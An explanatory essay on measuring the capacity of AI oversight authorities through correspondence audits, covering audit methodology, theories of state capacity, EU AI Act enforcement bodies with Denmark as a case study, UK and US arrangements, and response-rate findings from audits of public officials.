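# Measuring state capacity for AI oversight with correspondence audits

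## What is a correspondence audit, and what is state capacity?

A correspondence audit sends controlled written enquiries to many offices, varies some features of the enquiries at random, and records how each office responds. Social scientists developed the method to detect discrimination by employers and landlords, and later applied it to public officials. State capacity is a state's ability to carry out what its laws and policies require. Governments are passing laws on artificial intelligence and giving public bodies, here called oversight authorities, the job of supervising AI systems and their makers. That job often includes answering companies' questions and taking complaints from the public. Outsiders have few ways to find out whether an oversight authority can do its job, but one inexpensive way is to write to it and record how it responds.

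### An invented audit

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether town licensing offices treat lawyers better than other people. She lists 400 offices with working email addresses and writes a short message asking which permit a person needs to sell hot food from a stall on a public square, and how much the permit costs. She prepares two versions of the message, one signed "Anna Weber" and the other "Anna Weber, solicitor". The rest of the text, the subject line, the sending address and the sending time are the same.

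A computer then shuffles the list. The first 200 offices get the plain version and the remaining 200 get the solicitor version. Before sending anything, she sets a deadline, say 21 days, and decides that a reply counts only if somebody deals with the question, which excludes automatic acknowledgements. After 21 days she calculates each group's response rate, the share of enquiries that received a substantive reply in time. Suppose 110 of the 200 offices answered Anna Weber (55%) and 136 answered Anna Weber, solicitor (68%). The result of the audit is the difference, 13 percentage points.

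Why may she put those 13 points down to one word in a signature? The political scientist Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, sets out the logic by sorting the recipients into types. Some offices would answer either message. Some would answer neither. Some would answer only the solicitor, and a few, perhaps, only the private person. Nobody can observe an office's type, because each office receives one version. But the shuffle spreads the types about evenly over the two groups, as it does large towns, understaffed offices and broken mail servers. Offices that answer everybody add the same amount to both response rates and cancel out in the subtraction, and offices that answer nobody add nothing to either. What remains is

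effect = (share that would answer only the solicitor) − (share that would answer only the private person).

A 13-point difference could therefore be 13 minus 0, or 20 minus 7. Random assignment also leaves some room for chance. With 200 offices in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true effect runs from about 4 to about 22 points.

This reasoning holds only if she compares all 200 offices in one group with all 200 in the other. Suppose she also wants to know whether offices write more politely to solicitors, and compares the tone of the 110 replies to the private person with that of the 136 replies to the solicitor. The 136 probably include offices that would have ignored a private person, and those offices may be more brusque. The two sets of replies come from different mixtures of offices, so the shuffle no longer makes them comparable. Methodologists call this common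 mistake post-treatment bias. Coppock counts it in seven of 20 audits of legislators that an earlier review had collected.

In *Audit Studies*, the sociologist Gaddis (2018) uses "correspondence audit" only for tests by letter, email, web form or recorded call with hypothetical senders, and "in-person audit" for tests that use live people. He also distinguishes paired designs, in which every office receives both versions, from non-paired designs like the one above. Pairing can make the estimates more precise because each office serves as its own comparison, but an office that receives two nearly identical emails may become suspicious.

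The 13 points estimate the effect of the word the researcher randomly varied, but don't show why it had that effect. Officials may answer solicitors because they respect the profession, because they fear a lawsuit, or because the word makes the message look less like spam, and the design cannot separate these explanations. The word's position also matters, because an official sees the sender's name before opening the email but sees the signature only afterward. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry in Exposure* works out the bias that follows when a study puts a racially distinctive name in the address and all the other information about the sender in the body, so that an official can ignore the message because of the name alone. One remedy in that paper is to make every cue visible before the official decides whether to open the email.

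### From job applications to public officials

Activists in the United States sent matched pairs of people to test for discrimination in the 1940s and 1950s. In the late 1960s a British research team doubted that interviews would give a true picture, so it sent trios of testers (typically a white English person, a white immigrant and a black person) to ask about the same jobs and homes. In 1969 two other British researchers ran the first correspondence audit, using written applications instead of testers. They sent 256 matched applications in response to 128 job advertisements. In 1977 the US housing department adopted in-person testing, running 3,264 audits in 40 metropolitan areas.

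These studies all observe what people do because those who discriminate seldom admit it in a survey, especially where discrimination is illegal.

In the best-known correspondence audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name, and the résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. The method then spread quickly. Online applications and public email addresses had made it cheap, as Gaddis observes, and a small team could now do what had once taken a government department and a staff of trained testers.

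Correspondence audits spread to public officials through both government and academic work. US federal agencies had for some time been paying for audits of government programmes to check for racial discrimination. Among academics, an early and influential example was Butler and Broockman (2011), *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?* In October 2008, the two political scientists sent one email to each of 4,859 state legislators in 44 US states, asking for help with registering to vote. The sender was either "Jake Mueller" or "DeShawn Jackson", and some versions also signalled support for a party. They counted any reply that arrived by election day, 4 November, and the emails from DeShawn Jackson received fewer. They note that a member of staff may have written any given reply, so strictly the experiment tested legislators' official email addresses. That suits a study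 of public offices, which aims to test the office rather than the individual.

Butler and Broockman name the political scientist Robert Putnam as a predecessor. For *Making Democracy Work* (1993), a book about Italy's regional governments, Putnam contacted public officials to measure how responsive they were. Butler and Broockman added random variation in who seemed to be writing, which changed the question from how responsive officials are to whether they respond differently to different people.

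### The effect of a feature and the level of an office

In the licensing example, the Northport office received the plain version of the enquiry and never replied, while the Southmere office received the solicitor's version and replied in two days. The researcher has learned almost nothing about either office, because she sent each of them only one message and the messages differed. Her 13 points are an average over 400 offices, and they describe the effect of a feature of the enquiry.

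An office's level is how often it replies, or replies correctly, across a set of enquiries. To compare levels, a researcher has to write to each office several times and send every office the same set of enquiries, or sets that she has good reason to think are equally hard. If Northport gets a question about hot food and Southmere gets one about fireworks, a difference in their replies may come from the offices or from the questions. Suppose she sends both offices the same eight questions over a year, and Northport answers seven and Southmere three. She can report that Northport answered more of these enquiries, but not why. Northport may have more staff, less mail, a better website or a more demanding mayor, and none of these was randomly assigned, so the comparison is descriptive.

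Random assignment is still useful here, though in a more limited way. She can shuffle the order of the eight questions and the weeks in which they go out, so that no office gets all the hard ones in August. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't help explain the gap.

The effect of the sender's identity does not show how often offices reply overall. If all 400 offices ignored every message, the effect of "solicitor" would be zero, and a study of discrimination would find none. If offices answered 98% of solicitors and 88% of everyone else, the effect would be a sizeable 10 points, but the service would be excellent. Most audits of officials have studied who gets a reply, so the large literature they have produced does not show which offices work well.

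Both questions matter for AI oversight. Whether authorities answer a company's lawyer more readily than a worried parent is a question about an effect, and a standard correspondence audit can settle it if researchers can write to enough authorities. Whether one country's authority is better prepared than a neighboring country's is a question about levels. Readers of an audit should check which of the two the researchers set out to measure, because the same replies can look like evidence on either.

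### State capacity

State capacity is hard to measure, but its definitions agree on the core idea and differ in the details. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, found that many otherwise divergent works share the idea of a state's ability to implement its goals or policies. Savoia and Sen, in *Measurement and evolution of state capacity*, follow the economists Besley and Persson in describing it as the institutional capability to carry out policies that benefit households and firms.

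Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, thought existing measures of governance were poor, mostly because their makers had not settled what they were measuring. He defined governance as a government's "ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", and listed four ways to judge it: procedures, such as whether officials get their posts on merit; capacity, which he defined as resources and the professional quality of staff; outputs, such as literacy or public health; and autonomy, the freedom politicians give officials in how they do their work. He dropped outputs, kept capacity and autonomy as his two main dimensions, and argued that the right amount of autonomy rises with capacity, because a competent agency can use discretion well and an incompetent or corrupt one will abuse it.

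Fukuyama distinguishes four things that people treat as one when they call an office "capable." One is resources, meaning money, people and equipment. Resources matter, but they do not determine the rest. Fukuyama cites Judith Tendler's study of a poor, under-resourced state in the Brazilian Northeast that nonetheless governed well. Another is skill, meaning what the staff know and how they work. He credits more professional staff with part of the improvement in developing countries' central banks since the debt crises of the 1980s.

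Willingness is the factor that measures of state capacity most often leave out. Economists commonly gauge capacity by how much tax a state collects, but the United States collected far more during the two world wars than it chose to in peacetime, so a low tax take may reflect a preference. Hanson and Sigman warn more generally that anyone who judges capacity by the state's effects on society risks mistaking a decision not to use a power for an inability to use it.

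The last thing one can measure is results, and scholars disagree about whether to do so. Fukuyama objects that results have too many other causes. Pupils' test scores, for example, depend heavily on their families and friends. Two states with equal regulatory capacity can also get unequal outcomes because the society in one of them is better organised to resist, a point he takes from Joel Migdal. Others, among them Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman, replied that one should measure what a state produces. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* describes the field as divided into two camps over this. Fukuyama's approach is more practical for a new authority, because a body that opened last year has hardly any results to measure. Its drawback is that an office can have money, well-trained staff and full independence and still do very little.

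Hanson and Sigman define state capacity by core functions (defence, internal order, basic infrastructure and raising revenue) and divide it into extractive, coercive and administrative capacity. Regulating commercial activity falls under administrative capacity, which they say draws on capable officials, technical competence, record keeping, monitoring, coordination and reach across the territory. To measure state capacity, they used a statistical model to estimate the unobserved quantities behind 21 indicators, from census frequency to police numbers. Only the version with a single quantity gave stable results, and they conclude that the three capacities go together in practice. That conclusion is reasonable, though failing to find a second quantity is weaker evidence than finding that there is only one.

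Hanson and Sigman's scores, which cover 1960 to 2015, rate whole countries rather than individual agencies, so a country's score might support only a rough first guess about its AI authority. The Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg (QoG) redistributes the scores, and its *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* lists the source's last update as December 2020. Fukuyama had already argued that, ideally, there would be a measure for every major agency. He pointed to Brazil, where researchers had rated more than 300 federal agencies, and where a national average would hide the "islands of excellence" familiar to observers of the Brazilian state.

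The main advantage of an enquiry is that it tests a single agency, but a good reply tests only part of that agency's capacity. Suppose Northport replies within a week and gives the right permit and fee. Someone read the inbox, knew the rule or where to find it, and was willing to answer a stranger. That takes some skill and very few resources, and one conscientious clerk could do it all. Of the items on Hanson and Sigman's list, the reply requires capable officials and technical competence, as well as coordination if the message had to go to another desk. It does not require the ability to inspect a food stall or to close one whose owner has political connections. The researcher also learns nothing from it about whether fewer people get food poisoning.

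A reply is itself an output, so Fukuyama's objection partly applies. The researcher poses as the same citizen to every office, which removes one of the outside influences that make school results a poor measure. The offices' other mail still differs from town to town, so an office that gets 50 messages a day will handle hers under different conditions from one that gets five.

Silence is harder to interpret than a reply. If Southmere doesn't answer, it may have nobody who understands the question, nobody free to answer it, or an instruction from above to leave such messages alone. These are failures of skill, resources and will, respectively, but the researcher would record all three as no reply.

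## Which authorities are meant to answer questions about AI?

An office that ignores an enquiry may have had no duty to answer it, or no legal responsibility for AI. Before counting silence against an authority, an auditor needs to know which body is responsible and what the law requires it to do when a member of the public writes in. Neither is easy to establish in the European Union, because governments are still appointing the authorities that the EU AI Act requires, and an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the Act in July 2026.

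### The bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and requires companies to disclose others, for example by telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the Act's enforcement hybrid. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models such as GPT-5, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems.

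The EU AI Act requires every member state to appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market and enforces the Act. The authority can demand a company's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines. A job applicant who suspects that an employer's screening software breaks the rules would write to this body.

Every state must also appoint at least one notifying authority. This authority approves and monitors the organisations that carry out the outside assessments certain high-risk systems need before they go on sale. Most of its letters will presumably come from testing firms. If an auditor sent it the job applicant's question, the right response would be routing, which means passing the question to the office with the legal task.

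Because a state may have several market surveillance authorities, it must choose one as its single point of contact. *Governance*, by the German telecoms and energy regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes this role as serving both the public and the other market surveillance authorities. The contact point is the obvious place for an auditor to write first, but the number of authorities behind it varies widely. In Cyprus the Commissioner of Communications is contact point, market surveillance authority and notifying authority at once. *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Ireland's government announced in September 2025 that it was among the few fully ready to enforce the Act. By "ready" it meant that it had named about 15 authorities. A message to Ireland's contact point, a government minister, therefore tests whether a ministry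 can find the right one of 15 bodies, whereas the same message in Cyprus tests a single office.

The Act also gives a role to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and ombudsmen, which can request the documentation that companies must keep under it. All 27 states have named theirs, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, lists more than 200 across its country entries. Hungary and Latvia have one each, and Belgium, Germany and Spain have 20. Most of these bodies existed long before the Act, so they probably have working inboxes, but supervising AI is a small addition to their work.

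At EU level, enquiries go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the channels the office had set up by August 2026:

- A general complaints tool covers AI systems that only the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model.
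- A separate email channel serves companies that build products on another firm's general-purpose model and believe that firm has broken its obligations, for instance by withholding technical documentation.
- A whistleblower tool takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to the companies under the office's supervision.

The general tool and the email channel require senders to identify themselves, which an auditor using an invented sender could not do honestly. All three channels are also for reporting suspected breaches, and they have no option for a small firm that only wants to know whether a rule applies to it. It is easy to confuse the AI Office's responsibilities with those of the national authorities. A complaint about the AI in Instagram goes to the AI Office, but an advertiser using AI on Instagram remains under its national regulator. The AI Office may forward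 a complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

### What an enquirer can claim

Article 70 of the Act, one of the two articles that matter most to someone who writes in, deals with the authorities themselves. The European Commission's *Article 70* gives the wording in force since 27 July 2026. Member states had to publish electronic contact details for their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025. They must provide adequate money, equipment and people, including enough staff "permanently available" who understand AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. They must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether resources are adequate. These duties fall on governments and create no obligations from the authorities to enquirers. In an afternoon,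 an outsider can check only whether the contact details have been published.

Article 70 uses weaker wording for advice, saying that national authorities "may provide guidance and advice", in particular to small and medium-sized firms and start-ups. The July 2026 amendment added small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, but kept the word "may". An authority therefore doesn't violate Article 70 by leaving a start-up's question unanswered for a year. If the question concerns an AI system that other EU law also covers, such as a medical device, the authority should, as appropriate, consult the regulator responsible for that law before advising. An auditor who sets the same deadline for every question will penalise authorities that consult other regulators.

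Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority (RGPD, *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*). The complainant need not be the victim or a customer. The July amendment kept this right, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement.

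Article 85 of the AI Act gives complainants few rights after they file. The authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance work and handle them under procedures that it sets itself. The article sets no deadline and does not require the authority to tell the complainant anything. EU data protection law is stricter. It requires the authority to inform complainants of the progress and outcome of their case, and lets them go to court if they hear nothing for three months. Under the AI Act, an authority could lawfully log a complaint and use it to choose its next inspection without ever writing back, and an auditor would see only that no reply came.

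Other laws sometimes require a response where Article 85 does not. The EU treaties entitle any EU citizen to write to the Union's institutions in any of its official languages and receive an answer in the same language, so a citizen who writes to the AI Office has a right to a reply that Article 85 does not create against a national authority. National administrative law can also impose duties. Section 7 of Denmark's Public Administration Act, for example, requires an authority to give guidance, as needed, to people who ask about matters in its field, and to forward a misdirected written enquiry to the right authority where possible. Failing to route an enquiry may therefore be a breach in some countries and only poor service in others. An audit that ranks countries by response rate will partly reflect these legal differences unless the researchers also collect the rules.

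### How far governments have got

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint national authorities. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing, and others had announced a choice but not put it into law.

In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, Marcelin found that the Commission's official list had contact points for eight of the 27 states. In April the eight were Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, and the Commission marked the last three as awaiting a final national decision. On 17 June the Future of Life Institute rated nine states "clear" because they had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Twelve were partly clear, typically because a bill was pending or the government had appointed just one authority, and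 six had appointed neither.

Only five countries appear in both the Commission's group of eight and the Institute's group of nine: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. The Institute also rated Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta clear, but the Commission's April list had a dash beside each of them. The two months between the sources do not explain this difference. Denmark's law had been in force since August 2025 and Finland's since January 2026, and Hungary's decree dates from 2025. The Commission was still considering governments' notifications, so its list may lag behind national law. Conversely, the Commission named Latvia's consumer protection centre as contact point without reservation, while the Institute treated that choice as a suggestion in a ministry's report.

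Fifteen countries, among them Germany, France and Poland, were neither on the Commission's list nor rated clear. Some of them have probably made progress since. The lower house of Poland's parliament passed its AI bill on 11 June, and the upper house had yet to vote. Germany's cabinet had approved a draft law in February that still had to go through both chambers. The contact can also change in a country that has already chosen one. Ireland, for example, planned to move the role from the minister to a new National AI Office by 2 August 2026. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a database from the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, also lists national authorities. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that appoints no authority.

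A country without an authority may still have an office that answers questions. Austria is one of the six countries in the lowest group, but its broadcasting and telecoms regulator has an AI Service Desk to help people apply the Act. A question sent there might get a better answer than one sent to a newly appointed authority elsewhere. A good answer would be evidence of skill and willingness, but the desk cannot act on a complaint as a market surveillance authority could.

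### Denmark

The Institute rated Denmark clear because of a law that took effect on 2 August 2025. On 6 August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that nobody had yet settled which authorities would supervise the Act's transparency rules, which had begun to apply on 2 August. The responsible ministry said that work on naming them was under way. The tracker and the newspaper appear to contradict each other.

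Retsinformation's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025) appoints three national authorities: the Agency for Digital Government, the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration. It makes the Agency for Digital Government both notifying authority and single point of contact, without limiting either role to part of the AI Act. It divides market surveillance of the banned practices in Article 5 between the three bodies, but assigns no market surveillance tasks for the rest of the Act.

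| Subject of a question or complaint in August 2026 | Danish body with the market surveillance task |
|---|---|
| Manipulative AI, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, scraping faces from the internet, reading emotions at work or school | Agency for Digital Government |
| Predicting from a profile whether someone will commit a crime, sorting people by biometric data into groups such as race or religion | Data Protection Authority |
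| Banned practices in the courts' administrative work | Court Administration |
| A chatbot that doesn't disclose that it is AI, an unlabelled deepfake | None |

The penalties are similarly narrow, with fines for banned practices and for obstructing or misleading the authorities, but none for an unlabelled deepfake.

The government had planned to legislate in two steps. When the digital minister introduced the bill in February 2025, Stage Olsen (2025), in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, described it as a framework for supervising prohibited AI. That September the same minister, signing as Caroline Stage, sent the Danish parliament, the Folketinget, a draft of a broader law. Her covering letter, *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag* (Stage, 2025), explained that the existing law covered only the parts of the Act that had applied from February and August 2025. The new law would replace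 it and add rules on high-risk systems and transparency. The government's programme, filed with parliament, scheduled the bill for late February 2026. Danske Regioner (2025), the association of Denmark's regional governments, noted in its consultation reply that the law was planned to start on 2 August 2026. The supervisors would therefore have been in place on the day the transparency rules began to apply.

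The government had introduced the bill before the general election of March 2026, but the election caused it to lapse. In August the ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that a citizen who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business association Dansk Industri objected that companies could not put off their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and were entitled to expect authorities able to advise them.

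The tracker and the ministry were therefore both right. The Institute's rating records whether a state has appointed each kind of authority, which Denmark has, but not which rules those authorities may enforce. Anyone using the other eight "clear" ratings to decide where to send an enquiry should first check them against national law in the same way.

The agency was active in the area it did supervise. In September 2026, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced the end of the agency's first inspections for banned practices. A question about emotion recognition in an office and one about a deepfake could thus have reached the same Danish inbox in the same week, when the agency was actively supervising only the first issue. An auditor who sent only one of these questions would have reached a different conclusion about Denmark's oversight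 depending on which one she picked.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on its existing regulators. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 of them, asking each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on its progress every year (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*). The list includes the Information Commissioner's Office, the Financial Conduct Authority, the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the conservation body Natural England. The government chose regulators in sectors where it sees the most potential for AI, so the list is a poor guide to where a member of the public should complain. It omits Ofcom, which regulates online safety, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, an obvious place to write about a biased hiring tool.

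A ministerial letter gives the public no new right to an answer. What an enquirer can expect depends on each regulator's existing rules, which differ. The Information Commissioner's Office handles individual complaints about personal data. The Financial Conduct Authority does not resolve individual disputes between customers and banks, which go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, also missing from the list. If someone's bank used AI to refuse them a loan, the Authority would be correct to refer them promptly to the ombudsman. In the UK, an enquiry mostly tests whether a regulator recognises which AI questions it handles and knows where to send the others.

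Several US states have passed laws that give a named office the job of receiving reports about AI. Two of these laws took effect on 1 January 2026. One of them, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, requires the attorney general to run an online form for consumer complaints. The attorney general may then demand information from the company concerned, but does not have to.

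California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is about accidents and dangerous failures in the most advanced models. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". Developers must normally report within 15 days. The office must review developers' reports but isn't required to review the public's.

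New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services and gives developers of the largest models 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version agreed with the legislature takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after the California law. New York City's older law on AI hiring tools also depends on complaints, but has a separate enforcer. All of the state laws face some legal uncertainty because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An auditor should confirm that a statute is still in force before writing to the office it names.

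### Missing authorities

An audit of AI authorities has to begin by identifying its recipients, whereas Gaddis and other methodologists can assume that the auditor already has a list, such as Butler and Broockman's state legislators. The results of this search are also data. The auditor can search where an ordinary citizen would, in the Commission's list, the national law and the government's website, and record the date and whether she found a named body, a working address, and a legal task that covers her question.

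If a researcher leaves out the countries where she found no contact point, her results will make Europe look better than it is. Suppose she had written in April 2026 to the eight contact points on the Commission's list and all eight had answered. Her response rate would be 100% of the offices she contacted, but a citizen picking a member state at random would have had only an 8 in 27 chance, about 30%, of finding a listed contact point. She should report both figures, because the first measures how well existing offices answer and the second reflects whether governments have appointed them. In Denmark's case, the absence of an office also has to do with the date of an election.

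The marking of replies also depends on the date. In early August 2026, the correct answer to a Danish question about an unlabelled deepfake was that no authority had yet been given the task. A prompt reply from the Agency for Digital Government saying so would have deserved full marks.

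## What have audit experiments found about how public offices reply?

An AI authority's response rate is hard to judge without knowing how often other public offices reply to strangers. Researchers have sent such offices more than 100,000 test emails since 2008. Most of these researchers were studying discrimination, but the overall response rates they found can serve as a benchmark for auditing AI authorities.

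### Legislators and election officials

Butler and Broockman emailed state legislators' offices to ask for help with registering to vote, and 56.5% replied. Each email came from either Jake Mueller or DeShawn Jackson and asked about Democratic primaries, Republican primaries or primaries in general. When the email named no party, offices answered Mueller 60.5% of the time and Jackson 55.3%.

Some versions of the email stated the sender's party, which tested another explanation of that gap. About 90% of black voters had been backing Democrats, so Republican legislators might have ignored DeShawn Jackson because they assumed he would not vote for them, not because of his race. If so, the gap should close when the email states a party. Among Republican offices it narrowed from 8.1 points to 4.8, and that change may be due to chance. The legislator's own race was a better predictor. White legislators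 in each party answered DeShawn Jackson about seven points less often than Jake Mueller, while minority Democrats answered him 16.5 points more often.

On 4 September 2012, two months before a presidential election, White, Nathan and Faller (2014), in *What Do I Need to Vote*, emailed more than 7,000 county and town election officials in 48 US states, whose job includes informing the public. Half the emails mentioned voter ID laws in the news and asked what the sender needed to do to vote. The others asked whether people must vote in a primary to vote in the general election, which no state requires. The sender names were José Martinez, Luis Rodriguez, Greg Walsh and Jake Mueller.

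Officials answered about 71% of the emails, but their response rate was 3.5 to 4 percentage points lower for the two Latino names than for the others. The gap was about five points for emails about voter ID and two for emails about primaries, though this difference could be due to chance.

White and colleagues also checked whether the replies were accurate, which few audits of officials have done. Research assistants who could not see the sender's name compared each reply about voter ID with the state's law. Officials answered roughly 68% of the voter ID emails, but only 46% of those sent got an accurate answer. Latino senders were more likely to get a reply that sidestepped the question, for example by asking them to phone the office. Accuracy was hard to judge, and two assistants reading the same reply disagreed about it 23% of the time.

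The researchers had to drop Virginia and Minnesota from the analysis because Virginia offices had forwarded several of the emails to the same official, and replies from Minnesota showed that officials had discussed the messages with one another. Methodologists call it interference when one test enquiry changes how an office handles another. Interference can certainly happen among 27 national contact points if it can happen among thousands of scattered county clerks.

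### Housing offices, local services and schools

Einstein and Glick (2015), in *Does Race Affect Access to Government Services*, argued that election offices are unusual bureaucracies because voting is political and places on the electoral roll are not scarce. They tested public housing authorities, which allocate scarce housing under federal rules but with much local discretion. In 2014 they asked 1,017 authorities how to apply for housing and how long the waiting list was.

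The authorities answered 60.7% of black senders, 57.5% of white senders and about 53% of Hispanic senders, but neither minority's difference from the white rate was statistically significant. Only 48% of the replies gave the length of the waiting list, although the email asked for it. The replies did differ in tone. 61% of those to white senders opened with the sender's name, compared with 41% of those to Hispanic senders.

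A later experiment did not reproduce that difference in tone. In August 2020 another team sent the same message to 2,099 housing agencies, again under white and Hispanic names. If silence counts as an unfriendly reply, the gap between the two groups was 13 points in the original experiment and less than one point in the repeat. Einstein and Glick had used the names Santiago and Gabriela Martinez, while the repeat used names such as Joe Garcia, so officials in 2014 may have been reacting partly to a sender who sounded like a recent immigrant. Alternatively, the original finding may have been due to chance.

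Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, covered far more kinds of office. In spring 2015 they emailed 19,079 American local offices, signing as Jake Mueller, Greg Walsh, DeShawn Jackson or Tyrone Washington. Some emails asked only for opening hours, and others asked slightly harder questions, such as which documents a parent needs to enrol a child in school. Offices answered 71.7% of the emails with white-sounding names and 68.0% of those with black-sounding names.

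| Service | Offices | Response rate | Gap for black-sounding names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School districts | 9,873 | 74.8% | −3.5 |
| Job centres | 731 | 72.5% | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| County treasurers | 1,129 | 71.8% | −4.0 (could be chance) |
| Libraries | 4,894 | 67.0% | −4.1 |
| County clerks | 616 | 64.9% | −1.6 (could be chance) |
| Sheriffs | 1,836 | 49.8% | −7.4 |

School districts replied 25 percentage points more often than sheriffs, a far larger gap than any of the racial gaps. Offices that replied usually took about a day. The harder questions got slightly more replies than the question about opening hours. Giulietti and colleagues suggest that officials may have thought anybody could look up the hours.

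Many later audits have tested schools. Chalkbeat's *Principals show bias in responses to Black parents, new study finds* describes an experiment in which the political scientists Zachary Oberfield and Matthew Incantalupo emailed thousands of American high school principals about enrolling a child. Principals answered 64% of the emails from "Emily Walsh", whose son was called Greg, and 57% of otherwise identical emails from "Tamika Washington", whose son was called Jamal.

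Gaddis, Crabtree and colleagues later ran a larger experiment, emailing 52,792 principals in 33 states as fictitious white, Black, Hispanic and Chinese American parents. Their paper, *Racial/Ethnic Discrimination and Heterogeneity Across Schools in the U.S. Public Education System*, reports that principals whose schools were short of resources discriminated more against Chinese American families. If that pattern is general, low capacity partly causes unequal treatment, and an overstretched AI authority might favor some groups when deciding whose inquiries to answer. However, White and colleagues found that differences in resources did not explain the bias among election officials.

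### Averages over many experiments

*How Responsive are Political Elites* (Costa 2017) pooled 41 experiments, 33 of them in the United States and 13 of them unpublished. On average, officials answered 53% of the messages (95% confidence interval 48% to 57%). Response rates ranged from 19% in an experiment on American state legislators to 79% in one in Germany. In the 19 experiments where researchers also judged the quality of the replies, about 45% of messages got a reply they considered good.

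Costa also compared response rates across experiments with different features and found that elected officials replied 18 percentage points less often than unelected ones, perhaps because they receive more mail. The staff of an AI authority are unelected, so the 53% average is probably too low a benchmark for them. But only seven of the 41 experiments tested unelected officials, and those seven also differed from the rest in other ways. Costa's estimate of the difference was 33 points with another version of the model, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

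Officials were about nine percentage points less likely to answer senders from racial and ethnic minorities. In the American experiments, the gap was 14 points for Latino senders and 7 for black senders. Waiting longer for replies made no clear difference. The median researcher waited 35 days, and some waited for months.

Costa's review left out a Swedish experiment because its response rate was almost 100%. None of the experiments it included came near that rate. Swedish law requires officials to respond to every request from the public and to treat all requests equally. One country cannot prove that the law is the cause, since Swedish offices may also be better staffed or more used to email. But the gap makes legal differences between Europe's AI authorities, such as Denmark's duty to guide people who ask, look more important.

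It is less clear whether rules and monitoring also reduce bias. White and colleagues found no gap between Latino and white senders in places that the federal government was supervising under the Voting Rights Act, and a gap of about five points elsewhere. In a later article, they concluded that serious monitoring "may be our best bet" for fair elections. But the supervised places were not chosen at random, and Costa cites a study of state legislators that found the same bias in supervised and unsupervised states. *Interventions to reduce bureaucratic discrimination* (Thomann, James and Deruelle, 2025) reviews the research on such remedies and finds that their effects depend on context, through mechanisms that researchers do not yet understand.

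More recent meta-analyses cover employers and landlords as well as public offices. One, of 78 American correspondence audits, found that discrimination was most common in hiring and far less common in public services, education and medicine. *Missing Results of Discrimination* re-examined 52 audits with nearly 330,000 individual tests and warned against pooling men and women. In rental housing, landlords treated black men worse than white men, treated black women about the same as white men, and favoured white women. An analyst who compared only by race would miss most of this pattern. Most of the audits described above can't show such differences between men and women, because Butler and Broockman, White and colleagues, and Giulietti and colleagues used only men's names.

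### City governments in three countries

Few experiments have put the same question to officials in several countries, which is what a comparison of AI authorities would require. In *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*, Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023) did so with more than 6,000 cities in 2017 and 2018. Each message, written in the local language, told the mayor's office that the sender wanted to open a factory and asked for a website or a contact who could explain licences, fees and incentives. A city counted as responding if anyone sent a non-automatic reply within 90 days.

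Chinese cities answered 36.0% of the letters, German cities 37.4% and American cities 22.9%. The American figure is inflated because the researchers wrote again to American cities that had not replied within a week. Only 15.8% had answered by then. The researchers suspected that spam filters had caught some of the letters, but pointed out that those enquiries still went unanswered.

They randomly varied three things about the sender:

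- **Nationality.** German cities answered a local person 10.8 points more often than somebody representing a Chinese firm, and American cities did so 16.5 points more often. Chinese cities made no distinction between locals and the representative of an American firm.
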